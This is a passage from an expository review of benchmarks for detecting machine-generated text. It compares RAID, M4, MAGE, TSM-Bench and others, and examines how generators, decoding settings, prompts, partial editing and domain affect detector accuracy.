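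A detector can overfit, improving more on the benchmark than on other text, even if its developers don't cheat. In the RAID paper, Dugan and colleagues call the idea of a public benchmark for robustness to unfamiliar text "inherently limited", because developers who want a better score will concentrate on the kinds of robustness it tests. Reported accuracies would then be too high again.

The planned remedy included regular new versions of RAID, but the main test has not kept up. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026) reports leaderboard results on the hidden test set and lists the same eleven generators as in 2024, so developers have had more than two years to adapt to them. The paper says RAID reflects the state of detection at the time of its release and warns that newer generators may be harder to recognise.

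Some researchers still use RAID to test detectors on unfamiliar text. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), the detector was trained on a separate collection with a different set of generators, and one of its tests used 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID. A result like this is more comparable to the 79.0% for Binoculars than to the 99.4% for Leidos, although all three come from RAID.

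In 2024, Dugan and colleagues found that GPTZero caught 66.5% of RAID's unaltered machine texts at an FPR of 5%. GPTZero now advertises a detection rate on RAID of 95.7% at an FPR of 1%, and over 99% when discontinued generators are excluded. It says the benchmark has 672,000 texts, which matches RAID's full test set with the altered copies. The detector may have become much better in general, or its makers may have fitted it to RAID's generators and alterations. Either would raise its score on RAID, so telling them apart would require a test on generators that are new to the detector.

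## Which generators and decoding settings are included

A generator missing from a detector's training data can still write much like the generators included in it. In one of M4's tests, a classifier trained on paper abstracts generated by ChatGPT caught 97% of those by Cohere but only 35% of those by BLOOMz, both unseen in training. Decoding settings can matter as much as the choice of model.

### How generators differ

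Developers train each generator on its own collection of text, and train some further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Models also differ in size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. These differences affect the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, and so the text it produces.

The differences between generators are easy to see in RAID because all eleven were given the same titles. Dugan and colleagues measured perplexity with LLaMA 7B and found averages of 3.39 for ChatGPT's texts, 9.09 for human texts and 14.0 for MPT's. A detector that relies on low perplexity would therefore catch ChatGPT's texts more easily than MPT's. GPT-3's texts averaged 186 tokens and LLaMA 2's 404. GPT-2 repeated itself about three times as much as people did, while MPT's chat version did so less than people. Some of these gaps come from the decoding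 settings, since half of MPT's texts were generated with a repetition penalty and none of ChatGPT's were.

Texts from different generators also have something in common. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, fed human and machine texts to a Llama model and examined its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. Texts from each generator and domain formed a separate cluster, but a flat boundary could separate human from machine texts within each one. The boundaries learned from different datasets pointed in much the same direction. Detectors built on this idea improved AUROC by up to 0.11 on unfamiliar kinds of text. A detector may therefore handle a new generator better if it has learned the features generators share rather than only those specific to one.

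### Why 27 generators may offer less variety than 11

Nine of MAGE's 27 generators are versions of OPT, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and one is from the GLM family.

Different sizes of one model tend to give high probability to the same words. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten tokens to which models of different sizes gave the highest probability at the same point in a text. For both GPT-2 and Qwen2, two sizes typically shared about seven of the ten. These figures do not show how much less two unrelated models would share, because models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, which makes the same comparison difficult. They do suggest that adding a ninth version of OPT to a benchmark increases variety less than adding the first model from another family.

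RAID avoids most of this overlap by including only the largest model from each family. Dugan and colleagues also left out versions that third parties had modified, but included official chat versions to measure the effect of chat training separately.

The number of model families is also an imperfect measure of variety, because two models from the same family can differ more in how easily they are detected than two from different families. Binoculars detected 62.3% of the texts by Mistral's base model, 91.7% of those by its chat model and 97.6% of those by LLaMA 2's chat model.

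### Training on one generator and testing on another

In M4's generator grids, Wang and colleagues compared four generators within a single domain, either paper abstracts or Wikipedia articles, using five kinds of classifier.

The table shows how accurately abstracts are classified using GLTR's token rankings. Half of the test texts are human-written, so guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | ChatGPT | davinci-003 | Cohere | BLOOMz |
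|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3% | 65.3% | 96.9% | 65.5% |
| davinci-003 | 81.2% | 85.2% | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Cohere | 96.8% | 66.0% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| BLOOMz | 89.2% | 71.2% | 79.5% | 87.2% |

Training a classifier on ChatGPT text or on Cohere text gave almost the same results. The classifier trained on ChatGPT did badly on davinci-003 even though OpenAI made both models, so a model's developer did not reliably predict detection performance here.

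Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and Cohere share some patterns, and that detectors of every kind transfer between them. The second claim is too strong, because transfer can depend on the detector. ELECTRA, a relative of RoBERTa, was 92.7% accurate on ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles after training on Cohere's, but only 59.3% accurate on Cohere's after training on ChatGPT's.

BLOOMz's texts were the hardest to detect. The GLTR classifier trained on ChatGPT caught 35% of BLOOMz's abstracts. Wang and colleagues also tested the commercial version of GPTZero, unmodified. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles but 2% of BLOOMz's, and no more than 8% of BLOOMz's texts in any domain.

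Wang and colleagues suggest that BLOOMz writes differently because its makers trained it mainly on standard language-processing tasks. The mild repetition penalty used for its abstracts may have contributed, but it cannot be the main cause because GPTZero also failed to detect its text in the other domains, where BLOOMz had no such penalty.

RoBERTa was an exception. After training on ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles, it caught 99% of BLOOMz's, compared with 55% for abstracts. Wang and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa benefited because its pretraining data included Wikipedia. It may have learned to recognise genuine Wikipedia articles and flag everything else, which would not help with less familiar kinds of human writing.

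*MAGE* sets an easier test, because its classifiers train on six model families before being tested on the seventh. Longformer had an AUROC of 0.95 and an average recall of 86.61% in this test. It caught 89.9% of the machine texts, down from 98.3% when every family was in its training data. It correctly identified about 83% of human texts in both cases, whereas a new domain caused it to mislabel more of them as machine-written.

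Text from the OpenAI and FLAN-T5 models was the hardest for Longformer to detect when it had not been trained on them. Resetting the threshold with a small sample of suitable texts raised average recall on unseen families by only one point, so the threshold was not the main problem. Simpler detectors did worse. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.65 for GLTR and from 0.83 to 0.74 for FastText, which relies on word statistics.

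### RAID's results by generator

The table gives detection rates for Binoculars and GPTZero on RAID's unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 5%. "Outputs" is the number of texts each generator produced per human text.

| Generator | Chat model? | Outputs | Binoculars | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 4 | 68.9% | 38.8% |
| MPT | No | 4 | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| Mistral | No | 4 | 62.3% | 28.9% |
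| GPT-3 | No | 2 | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Cohere | No | 2 | 94.8% | 43.9% |
| MPT chat | Yes | 4 | 70.8% | 85.9% |
| Mistral chat | Yes | 4 | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| LLaMA 2 chat | Yes | 4 | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Cohere chat | Yes | 2 | 95.4% | 74.6% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 2 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 2 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| All texts | | | 79.6% | 66.5% |

Both detectors did better on each chat model than on its non-chat counterpart. Most of the twelve detectors followed this pattern, though a few did slightly worse on MPT's chat version. Chat training seems to make text more predictable. Perplexity, measured with LLaMA 7B, falls from 7.74 for Mistral to 4.31 for its chat version, and from 14.0 for MPT to 7.06 for its chat version.

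GPT-3 is marked "no" because it is not a chat model, but OpenAI had already trained this version to follow instructions, which may be why Binoculars detected nearly all of its texts.

GPTZero's weakness on Mistral's news articles extends to other domains and generators. For four of the five non-chat models, it detected fewer than half of the texts. Tests on OpenAI's chat models alone would not have revealed this weakness.

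### Greedy decoding, random sampling and the repetition penalty

RAID uses two decoding methods. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while random sampling, run at a temperature of 1, can pick any token, however improbable.

Greedy text is usually the easiest to detect, because it contains only the tokens its generator found most predictable. It also tends to repeat itself. A repetition penalty discourages this by reducing the probability of tokens that the generator has already used. If $x_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

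$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(x_i/(T\theta_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(x_j/(T\theta_j)\right)},$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1.2 in RAID if the token has already appeared and 1 if it has not.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, and the temperature is 1. Without a penalty, their probabilities are about 57%, 35% and 8%. If the first token has already appeared, the penalty lowers its score from 3 to 2.5, and the probabilities become about 45%, 45% and 10%. The penalty also applies to common words, so after a few sentences it makes "the" and "of" less likely. A detector can therefore rate the text as less predictable than human writing.

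RAID has no texts generated with a repetition penalty from closed models, because OpenAI's related "presence penalty" subtracts from a token's score instead of dividing it, and Cohere did not document how its version worked.

Dugan and colleagues report that the repetition penalty reduced detection rates by up to 38 points, whether they used greedy decoding or random sampling. That figure appears to be an average over groups of detectors, because some individual detectors lost much more. The next table gives detection rates for text from RAID's open base models (GPT-2, Mistral and MPT) and open chat models (LLaMA 2, Mistral and MPT).

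| Setting | Binoculars, base | Binoculars, chat | GPTZero, base | GPTZero, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Greedy with penalty | 62.3% | 86.6% | 34.6% | 93.7% |
| Random | 72.4% | 99.7% | 9.4% | 98.4% |
| Random with penalty | 0.6% | 60.6% | 4.8% | 82.5% |

Random sampling barely changed detection rates for chat models but changed them a lot for base models. This is probably because a chat model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, so a random draw usually picks one of them anyway. The penalty lowered detection rates for both.

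The 0.6% is worse than guessing, since a detector that assigned scores at random would catch 5% of the machine texts at an FPR of 5%. Binoculars caught fewer because it scored the penalised texts as more human-like than most of the human texts.

On news articles alone, Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4's texts with greedy decoding but 0.1% of those from Mistral's base model with random sampling and the repetition penalty. These results differ in both generator and settings, and the table shows the two effects separately. Changing only the settings lowered the detection rate on the base models from 99.9% to 0.6%, but Binoculars still caught 60.6% of the chat models' texts under the most difficult setting.

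Other detectors that did well on news did similarly badly on some combinations of model and decoding settings. Fast-DetectGPT scored 100% on GPT-4 with greedy decoding but 0% on MPT with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Originality, a commercial detector, scored 100% on ChatGPT but 14% on MPT with greedy decoding and the penalty. The winners of the RAID shared task showed that detectors can still recognise penalised text after training on it.

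### Settings that RAID leaves out

Many generators use a compromise between greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling. Top-k sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both exclude improbable tokens, which people use quite often. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that about 18% of the tokens in human texts fell outside a model's ten most probable choices, so top-k sampling from that model with *k* = 10 could not have produced those texts.

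Classifiers trained on just two measurements, how predictable a text is and how varied its wording is, performed worse when the generator could choose from more tokens. With top-k sampling, the AUROC fell from 0.988 at *k* = 1 (equivalent to greedy decoding) to 0.924 at *k* = 15. With top-p sampling, it fell from 0.978 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.935 at *p* = 0.95. The exact values are uncertain because the software's default settings may have restricted the choices further, but the trend is clear.

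*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee et al., 2023) found that text generated with top-k or top-p sampling was easier to detect, on average, than text from unrestricted sampling. RAID's results for random sampling may therefore understate how well a detector would do on the restricted sampling that many people use.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested 37 decoding configurations in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. Changing only the repetition penalty could lower a detector's AUROC from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which is consistent with Binoculars' sharp drop in performance on RAID texts generated with a repetition penalty.

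The practical importance of these failures is less clear. Dugan and colleagues say that random sampling with a penalty often sounds more human, which would make it attractive to someone trying to avoid detection. But text can also be hard to detect because it is poorly written. In tests by Garcés Arias and colleagues, the least detectable settings were for the contrastive search method, with an AUROC as low as 0.53. People rated that method's texts 2.30 out of 5 for quality on average, compared with 3.26 for human texts. A detector's failure on incoherent text matters less to a teacher than its failure on a good essay, but both lower a benchmark score by the same amount.

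### How a different mix reverses a ranking

RAID weights every text equally in its overall scores (79.6% for Binoculars and 66.5% for GPTZero), so an open model with four outputs per human text counts twice as much as a closed model with two. GPT-2, released in 2019, supplies 12% of the machine texts, and GPT-4 supplies 6%.

The six open models produced 24 outputs per human text and the five closed ones produced 10, for a total of 34. Binoculars' detection rates add up to 436.5 for the open models and 480.9 for the closed ones, so its overall rate is

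$$\frac{4 \times 436.5 + 2 \times 480.9}{34} = 79.6.$$

The same calculation for GPTZero gives 66.5. If each of the eleven generators had counted equally, Binoculars would have scored 83.4% and GPTZero 68.9%.

A teacher is probably more concerned about chatbots than about base models. Averaged over only the six chat models, weighted equally, Binoculars scores about 91.2% and GPTZero about 91.9%, so Binoculars goes from leading by 13 points to trailing by less than one. The detectors are the same, and so are their thresholds, because Dugan and colleagues set them using only the human texts.

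The chat models' average still includes texts generated with a repetition penalty, a setting most people never see when they use a chatbot through its website. Without those texts, Binoculars is ahead again, with about 97.7% against 94.5%.

Which detector ranks higher on RAID depends on which of its texts are counted. RAID's advantage is that it publishes enough detail for readers to recalculate the average for a different purpose.

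### How a set of generators ages

The newest generator with a known release date in any of the four benchmarks is Mistral 7B, from September 2023. The scores above show how detectors from 2023 and 2024 performed on models that newer ones have since replaced.

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of whether a detector still works after the chatbot it was trained on is updated. They collected ChatGPT's answers to the same ELI5 questions in March and September 2023, then trained XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on each set. The classifier trained on the March answers detected 99.8% of the September ones, while the one trained on the September answers detected only 92.0% of the March ones. The test covered six months of one chatbot in one domain, and is much weaker evidence about how well a detector would work on a completely new model.

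Later studies disagree about whether newer generators are harder to detect. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites evidence that detectors flag text from older and smaller models more easily. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared F1 with the release dates of nearly 30 generators and found the opposite for one of its two detectors, whose F1 rose by 0.109 for each later year of release. The other detector showed no significant trend.

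*LLMTrace* warns against concluding that newer models are easier to detect. Its older generators included small open models, such as LLaMA 7B, that were rare in the detectors' training data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were similar to the models in that data. After allowing for this difference, release date no longer seemed to matter.

RAID's results support the same explanation. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, trained only on GPT-2 text, did far worse on GPT-4 text than on GPT-2 text, while Binoculars, trained on neither, did better on GPT-4. Detectors become outdated when text from new generators differs in the features the detectors rely on, which happens much more slowly for some than for others.

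Garcés Arias and colleagues trained their simple classifier only on GPT-2's output and tested it on output from five newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. Its average AUROC was 0.949, within 0.002 of classifiers trained on the newer models themselves. However, GPT-2 and the newer models used the same range of decoding settings, so the result does not show that the classifier would also work on new settings.

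In June 2026, *WaveDetect* reported tests of detectors on successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Its own detector's AUROC was the highest on average and changed the least from version to version, with Binoculars close behind. Two other detectors were also stable, but their AUROCs were poor throughout.

Baidya and colleagues were less optimistic in March 2026. They tested detectors trained on ChatGPT or Mistral 7B text on five other open models and concluded that none generalised reliably when both the generator and the domain were new. The five models included LLaMA 2, from 2023, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. Quaremba and colleagues also used RAID's 2023 generators for part of their 2026 tests. Recent studies can therefore still rely on older generators, and none of these covers the models of late 2026.

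Human writing changes as well. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) simulated AI writing spreading after 2010 by limiting a detector's human training texts to those written by then. On human-written paper abstracts, the detector estimated that 2.3% of the sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020 were machine-written. A benchmark with new generators and old human texts would miss this kind of error.

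One response is to keep retraining the detector. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* describes a detector that runs on a website, with plans to update its training data as popular models change. A published score for such a detector may soon refer to a version that is no longer available.

Dugan and colleagues cannot add a domain to RAID with the same eleven generators, because OpenAI withdrew RAID's GPT-3 model in January 2024 and Cohere does not number the versions of its model. They could replace the generators, but they would then have to rerun every detector to make old and new leaderboard entries comparable.

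## What the generators were asked to write

Nearly all the machine texts in HC3, M4, MAGE and RAID are entirely machine-written, as when a student asks a chatbot for a whole essay. Few are human texts with light machine edits, such as an essay that a student wrote and then asked a chatbot to punctuate better.

### Prompts in the four benchmarks

For some of HC3's sources, Guo and colleagues added an instruction to the questions to make ChatGPT's answers more comparable to the human ones. People who answer on ELI5 are supposed to keep things simple, so the team ended each ELI5 question with "Explain like I'm five". Without that instruction, a detector might have separated the answers by how technical they were. But most of HC3's English questions come from ELI5, so most of ChatGPT's English answers are probably simpler than it would write by default.

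For M4, Wang and colleagues used between two and eight styles of prompt per source. This makes it harder for a classifier to rely on patterns that one wording produces, such as a stock opening sentence. The prompts were still mostly requests for a new text on a given subject. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from M4's successor, M4GT-Bench, that requests a summary of a Wikipedia article but includes only the article's title, not its text.

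MAGE used continuation prompts and two other types with its three OpenAI models. A topical prompt gives a subject or headline, and a source-specified prompt also names the source the text should seem to come from, such as the BBC. Texts from source-specified prompts were the hardest to detect, perhaps because naming the BBC leads a model to imitate BBC articles.

RAID uses one prompt template for each kind of writing, with separate wordings for chat models and for models that only continue text. Each prompt includes a title but no target length. Sharing templates makes the generators easier to compare, but the lack of a target length helps explain why the average length of their outputs differs so much. Because the prompts hardly vary, RAID also can't be used to measure how much a detector's score depends on the prompt.

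*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave its generators more information. A model first summarised each human text, and a generator then wrote a new text from the summary, aiming for a set length. *DETECTRL-X* describes these texts as a significant challenge for existing detectors, which is true of detectors that need no training. However, a classifier fine-tuned on such texts had a macro-F1 of almost 100% on new ones.

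### Four jobs for a Wikipedia editor

The main task in all of these benchmarks is to write something new. But *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a significant share of the requests people send to language models are for editing existing text.

*WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses three tasks for which Wikipedia editors had said a language model could be useful: writing the first paragraph of a new section, summarising an article for its introduction, and rewriting a biased passage in a neutral tone. The texts are in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese and come from four generators: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Of the eight detectors tested, the two trained classifiers averaged 78% accuracy and the other six averaged 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

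TSM-Bench extends this work with two more generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and a fourth job, continuing a paragraph that a person had begun. It has 152,910 machine texts and tests twelve detectors. The prompts are much more detailed than a title:

- For a new paragraph, GPT-4o turned the human-written paragraph into a list of questions. A program searched the web for answers, and the generator received both the questions and the passages found.
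- For a summary, the generator received the article, a description of what a Wikipedia introduction should do, and an example.
- For a neutral rewrite, it received the biased passage, Wikipedia's policy on neutrality and five examples, with an instruction to change as little as possible.

The table shows accuracy on the English texts, averaged over the six generators. GECScore relies on people making more grammatical mistakes than models do, so it measures how much a text changes when GPT-3.5 corrects its grammar. The third detector, mDeBERTa, is a multilingual classifier trained separately for each task and generator.

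| Task | Binoculars | GECScore | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph of a section | 57.8% | 75.6% | 89.0% |
| Continuing a paragraph | 52.1% | 56.1% | 86.2% |
| Summarising an article | 60.4% | 75.8% | 90.4% |
| Neutralising a paragraph | 57.1% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| Neutralising a sentence | 51.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

On every task, Binoculars does little better than guessing. The trained classifier does much better, except on single sentences, and the pattern is the same for its results in Portuguese and Vietnamese.

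However, each of these tests used the same task mDeBERTa had trained on. When Quaremba and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on the others, using GPT-4o's English texts, average accuracy was 72.1% after training on summaries, 60.5% after training on first paragraphs, and close to 50% for the other two tasks. A detector trained on one kind of request may therefore not recognise text written for another, just as it may not recognise text from an unseen generator or domain.

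### Do generic prompts overstate performance?

TSM-Bench argues that earlier benchmarks probably overestimated how well detectors work, because they relied on generic prompts such as "Write a Wikipedia article about" followed by a title. Its most direct evidence comes from tests of four off-the-shelf detectors, including Binoculars, on English texts by GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on articles from the generic prompt, but only 47% to 73% accurate on the editing tasks.

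Differences in text length may account for part of this gap. The generic prompt set a minimum of 250 words, while the editing tasks produced a paragraph or a single sentence, and the paper does not mention matching the lengths in this experiment.

Formatting may have helped too. The team found that an mDeBERTa classifier trained on the generic Wikipedia articles relied heavily on "==" and "#", which mark section headings. That makes these articles easy to detect, but it doesn't show that film reviews or poems written from generic requests would be just as easy to detect.

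The choice of prompts also made the editing tasks harder for detectors. For each task, the researchers compared several prompts and generally kept the one whose output was closest to the human text. For first paragraphs in English, this raised BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.02 to 0.25. The chosen prompt used questions drawn from the human paragraph, and the web search could easily have found copies of the Wikipedia article. An editor starting a new section has no finished paragraph to draw questions from, so although the tasks are realistic, the generators probably had more help than most editors would give them.

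A second experiment controlled for length better. The team cut all texts to 160 tokens, left out the shortest third of the task texts, and trained mDeBERTa classifiers on either generic or task-specific GPT-4o text. In English, the classifiers trained on generic articles, news or reviews were at most 73.3% accurate on first paragraphs and summaries. The one trained on first paragraphs and summaries averaged 89.7% across all test sets, including the generic ones. Length therefore can't explain the whole gap. Headings probably can't either, because the classifier trained on short reviews also did badly.

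"Generic" is used broadly here, though. The review prompt supplied the first few words of a real review, much like MAGE's continuation prompts, and the news prompt supplied the article's main points.

In the same research group's study of linear probes, the detectors that read a Llama model's internal activations, Quaremba and colleagues also ran Binoculars on both RAID and TSM-Bench. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 on four of RAID's generators but between 0.49 and 0.63 on TSM-Bench's four editing tasks. The benchmarks also differ in domain, length and generators, so the prompts are only one possible cause of the gap. After training on each task, the better of the two kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98, so the edited and summarised texts do contain detectable traces of the model that Binoculars doesn't measure.

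Good evidence supports the narrower claim that a high score on text generated from titles does not reliably predict whether a detector will recognise machine-written summaries or edits. How far scores drop on those tasks is much less certain. Generic prompts are still the right test for some purposes. A teacher worried about students submitting whole essays from a chatbot would learn more from a detector's score on text from RAID's prompts than from its score on neutralised Wikipedia sentences.

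### When part of the text is human

A simpler explanation for some of TSM-Bench's low scores is that people wrote much of the "machine" text. In the continuation task, a person wrote the first half of the paragraph, and in the neutralising task, the generator had to change as little as possible. When human editors neutralised the English sentences, they deleted only 14% of the words on average and added 7%, and the generators' edits were similarly sparse. A detector that classifies such a sentence as human is marked wrong even though a person wrote most of the words.

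These texts have no obviously correct label. An essay with a single comma corrected by a model could count as machine text under the broad definition by Crothers and colleagues, while a heavily edited essay could still count as human if the label depends on who wrote most of the words.

Wu and colleagues use three classes in their eight-language benchmark: human text, machine text, and human text that a model has refined by polishing, expanding or condensing it. Machine text that a model refines still counts as machine text. They argue that a detector should distinguish refined human text from machine text because using a model to improve one's own writing is generally acceptable, while submitting text that a model wrote is often not.

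The third class makes the task harder. mDeBERTa's macro-F1 fell from almost 100% with two classes to 96.8% with three on familiar sources, and from 96.0% to 79.2% on unseen domains. Binoculars fell from 75.9% to 44.1% on familiar sources, though the score from guessing would also fall, from about 50% to 33%.

The researchers used a single model, Qwen-Max, for all the refining. A classifier could therefore do well by learning how Qwen-Max edits, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect essays that students have polished with a different chatbot. The class is also very broad, since it includes both essays with a few smoother sentences and short notes that Qwen-Max has expanded with new details.

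Three classes still leave out machine text that someone has disguised as human writing. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) uses four classes to separate this "humanized" text from human text that a model has polished. Both combine human and machine work, but a university would probably treat them very differently.

### Measuring the amount of editing

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, treat AI involvement as a matter of degree. They built APT-Eval from 300 human texts, including blog posts, emails, speeches and paper abstracts, by asking five models to polish each text in eleven ways. Four of the requests described the amount of polishing in words, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified the share of words to change, from 1% to 75%. After discarding versions whose meaning had changed too much, they had 14,713 polished texts.

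The models did not always change as much or as little of a text as the prompt requested. The researchers measured the changes with Jaccard distance, the share of all the distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them. When they asked GPT-4o to change 10% of the words, the average distance was 0.21, about what one would expect. When they asked for 75%, it was only 0.42, which corresponds to replacing roughly a quarter of the words. "Extremely minor" polishing gave a distance of 0.20 with GPT-4o and 0.09 with Llama 3.1 70B. The requested amount is therefore a poor guide to how much of a text is machine-written.

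Saha and Feizi then ran twelve detectors on the polished texts. GLTR flagged 6.8% of the untouched human texts but 26.9% of those in which GPT-4o was supposed to change 1% of the words, probably because polishing removes typing errors. Language models assign misspelt words a very low probability, so correcting a few can make a whole text look more predictable.

More editing often made little difference to how many texts the detectors flagged. RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% whether the request was to change 1% or 75% of the words.

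The commercial detectors also flagged many lightly polished texts. GPTZero flagged 7.5% of the untouched texts and 64.7% of those given "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2 7B. Pangram flagged none of the untouched texts and 42.6% of the polished ones. But the researchers used very low thresholds, 0.03 for GPTZero and 0.01 for Pangram, which they chose to separate human from fully machine-written text as accurately as possible. Customers who act only on high scores would flag fewer texts.

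Saha and Feizi also conclude that detectors penalise people who use older or smaller models, because texts polished by Llama 2 were flagged most often. But Llama 2 may have changed the texts more than the other models did. About a third of its "extremely minor" versions are missing from the final collection, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which suggests that it often rewrote texts it was supposed to touch up.

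They describe flags on lightly polished texts as false positives, which assumes that such texts should count as human. That is reasonable for a corrected typo, but less so for one of their game reviews, in which major polishing changed nearly every phrase and turned "no performance problems" into "a seamless performance".

*EditLens* directly predicts how much AI has edited a text. Thai and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram, measured how similar each edited text was to its human original and checked these measurements against people's judgements. They then trained a model to make the prediction from the edited text alone, since a teacher would not have the original. The paper reports an F1 of about 95% when the model sorts texts into two classes.

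EditLens did much worse when Quaremba and colleagues used it as an ordinary two-way detector on four of RAID's generators, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.65. It may perform poorly on unfamiliar text, or the two teams may have run it differently. Quaremba and colleagues trained their own probes only on texts labelled human or machine, yet the better version's scores rose with the amount of editing in APT-Eval. A two-way detector's scores can therefore reflect how much a text was edited, but applying a threshold discards that information.

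One number can also hide different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a model that scores each word and separates the scope of the editing, $Q$, from its intensity, $M$. The overall amount is

$$S = Q \times M.$$

If a chatbot lightly changes half of an essay ($Q = 0.5$, $M = 0.2$), the result is 0.1, the same as if it completely rewrites a tenth of the essay ($Q = 0.1$, $M = 1$). A teacher might not mind the first but object to the second if the rewritten part were the conclusion.

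### What "machine" means under each scheme

The same verdict can describe who wrote the first draft or how much a model changed it. The table applies each set of labels to a human essay that a chatbot has lightly polished. The EditLens cut-offs come from *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which treats scores below 0.16 as human and above 0.63 as AI-generated.

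| Labels | The polished essay | Meaning of "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes in HC3, M4 and RAID | Not included | A model wrote the text from a question, title or similar prompt |
| Two classes in TSM-Bench | Machine | A model wrote or edited at least part of the text |
| Three classes in DetectRL-X | Refined human text | A model wrote the original text |
| Four classes | Polished human text | A model wrote the text and nobody disguised it |
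| EditLens with two cut-offs | Human or edited, depending on the score | The estimated amount of AI editing is above 0.63 |

MAGE's paraphrase test follows the same rule as TSM-Bench.

DetectRL-X and EditLens can label the same text differently without either being wrong. If a chatbot rewrites nearly every sentence of a student's essay, DetectRL-X still classifies the essay as refined human text because a person wrote the original. EditLens could correctly score it above 0.63 and label it AI-generated. A university that forbids students to submit a chatbot's ideas needs labels like those in DetectRL-X, while one that forbids a chatbot's wording needs scores like those from EditLens.

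## Which kinds of writing and what lengths are included

A detector can do well on news and badly on film reviews, even when the same generator wrote both from the same kind of prompt. Kinds of writing differ in vocabulary, formality and predictability, and a detector can mistake these differences for signs of who wrote a text.

### What changes from one domain to another

Wang and colleagues counted the different words in each of M4's English texts. Wikipedia articles average 334 when written by people and 158 when written by ChatGPT, so a varied vocabulary is a fairly good sign that a person wrote the article. Paper abstracts average 128 for people and 121 for ChatGPT. A cut-off of 250 different words would suit Wikipedia but would label nearly every abstract machine-written. A cut-off of 125, chosen for abstracts, would let many of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles pass as human.

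Some clues to machine authorship reverse from one kind of writing to another. For *MAGE*, Li and colleagues ran a grammar-correction program on human and machine texts. The machine texts needed no more corrections than the human ones, and sometimes fewer, in reviews, forum posts and amateur stories, but they needed more in news, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific writing. A detector that treats good grammar as a sign of a machine, as GECScore does, therefore relies on a rule that is wrong for edited prose.

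Length is also an unreliable way to tell ChatGPT's answers from people's. ChatGPT's answers are longer on average in four of HC3's five English sources, and on general-knowledge questions they average 132 words, compared with 35 for people's. In the computer science part, where the human texts come from Wikipedia, people's answers are longer, averaging 229 words to ChatGPT's 208.

Training on a single domain gives a classifier no information about which clues hold elsewhere. Training on several domains helps, but the classifier can also learn to use the domain itself as a clue. In MAGE's training set, 61% of the Yelp reviews are human-written, compared with 12% of the texts from TLDR, one of MAGE's two news sources. A classifier could improve its training score by favouring the label "human" for texts that resemble Yelp reviews.

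HC3 covers subjects with different vocabularies, including finance, medicine and computer science, but nearly all the texts that Guo and colleagues collected are answers to questions, or Wikipedia descriptions recast as answers. A high score on HC3 is therefore evidence of how well a detector handles explanatory answers on several subjects, but little evidence of how well it handles stories, news or recipes.

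### M4's cross-domain results

The table shows RoBERTa's results from M4's grid of training and test sources. In this part of the grid, davinci-003 generated the machine texts for both training and testing. The first number in each cell is the percentage of human texts that RoBERTa classified as human, calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The second is the percentage of machine texts it classified as machine-generated. The table leaves out tests on peer reviews, where human texts far outnumbered machine ones.

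| Trained on | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.4 / 99.8 | 94.4 / 1.2 | 97.8 / 0.2 | 95.6 / 54.0 |
| WikiHow | 5.4 / 87.4 | 99.0 / 99.8 | 17.4 / 99.8 | 95.0 / 95.0 |
| Reddit | 45.4 / 40.2 | 87.8 / 88.4 | 87.2 / 100 | 100 / 4.8 |
| arXiv | 11.0 / 100 | 13.8 / 96.8 | 9.0 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.0 |
| Peer reviews | 99.8 / 3.4 | 100 / 0.4 | 100 / 3.8 | 100 / 6.6 |

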